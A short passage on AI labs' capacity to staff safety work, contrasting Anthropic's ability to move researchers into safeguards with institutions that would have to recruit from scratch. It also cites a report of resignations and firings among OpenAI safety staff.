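The expansion relied on people and tools already in place. Anthropic could move researchers from training to safeguards because it employed them, whereas a government or university starting from nothing would first have to recruit and train people. A company can also lose safety staff when it needs them most. Zvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports resigned in October over the company's safety culture, and that OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the same time.
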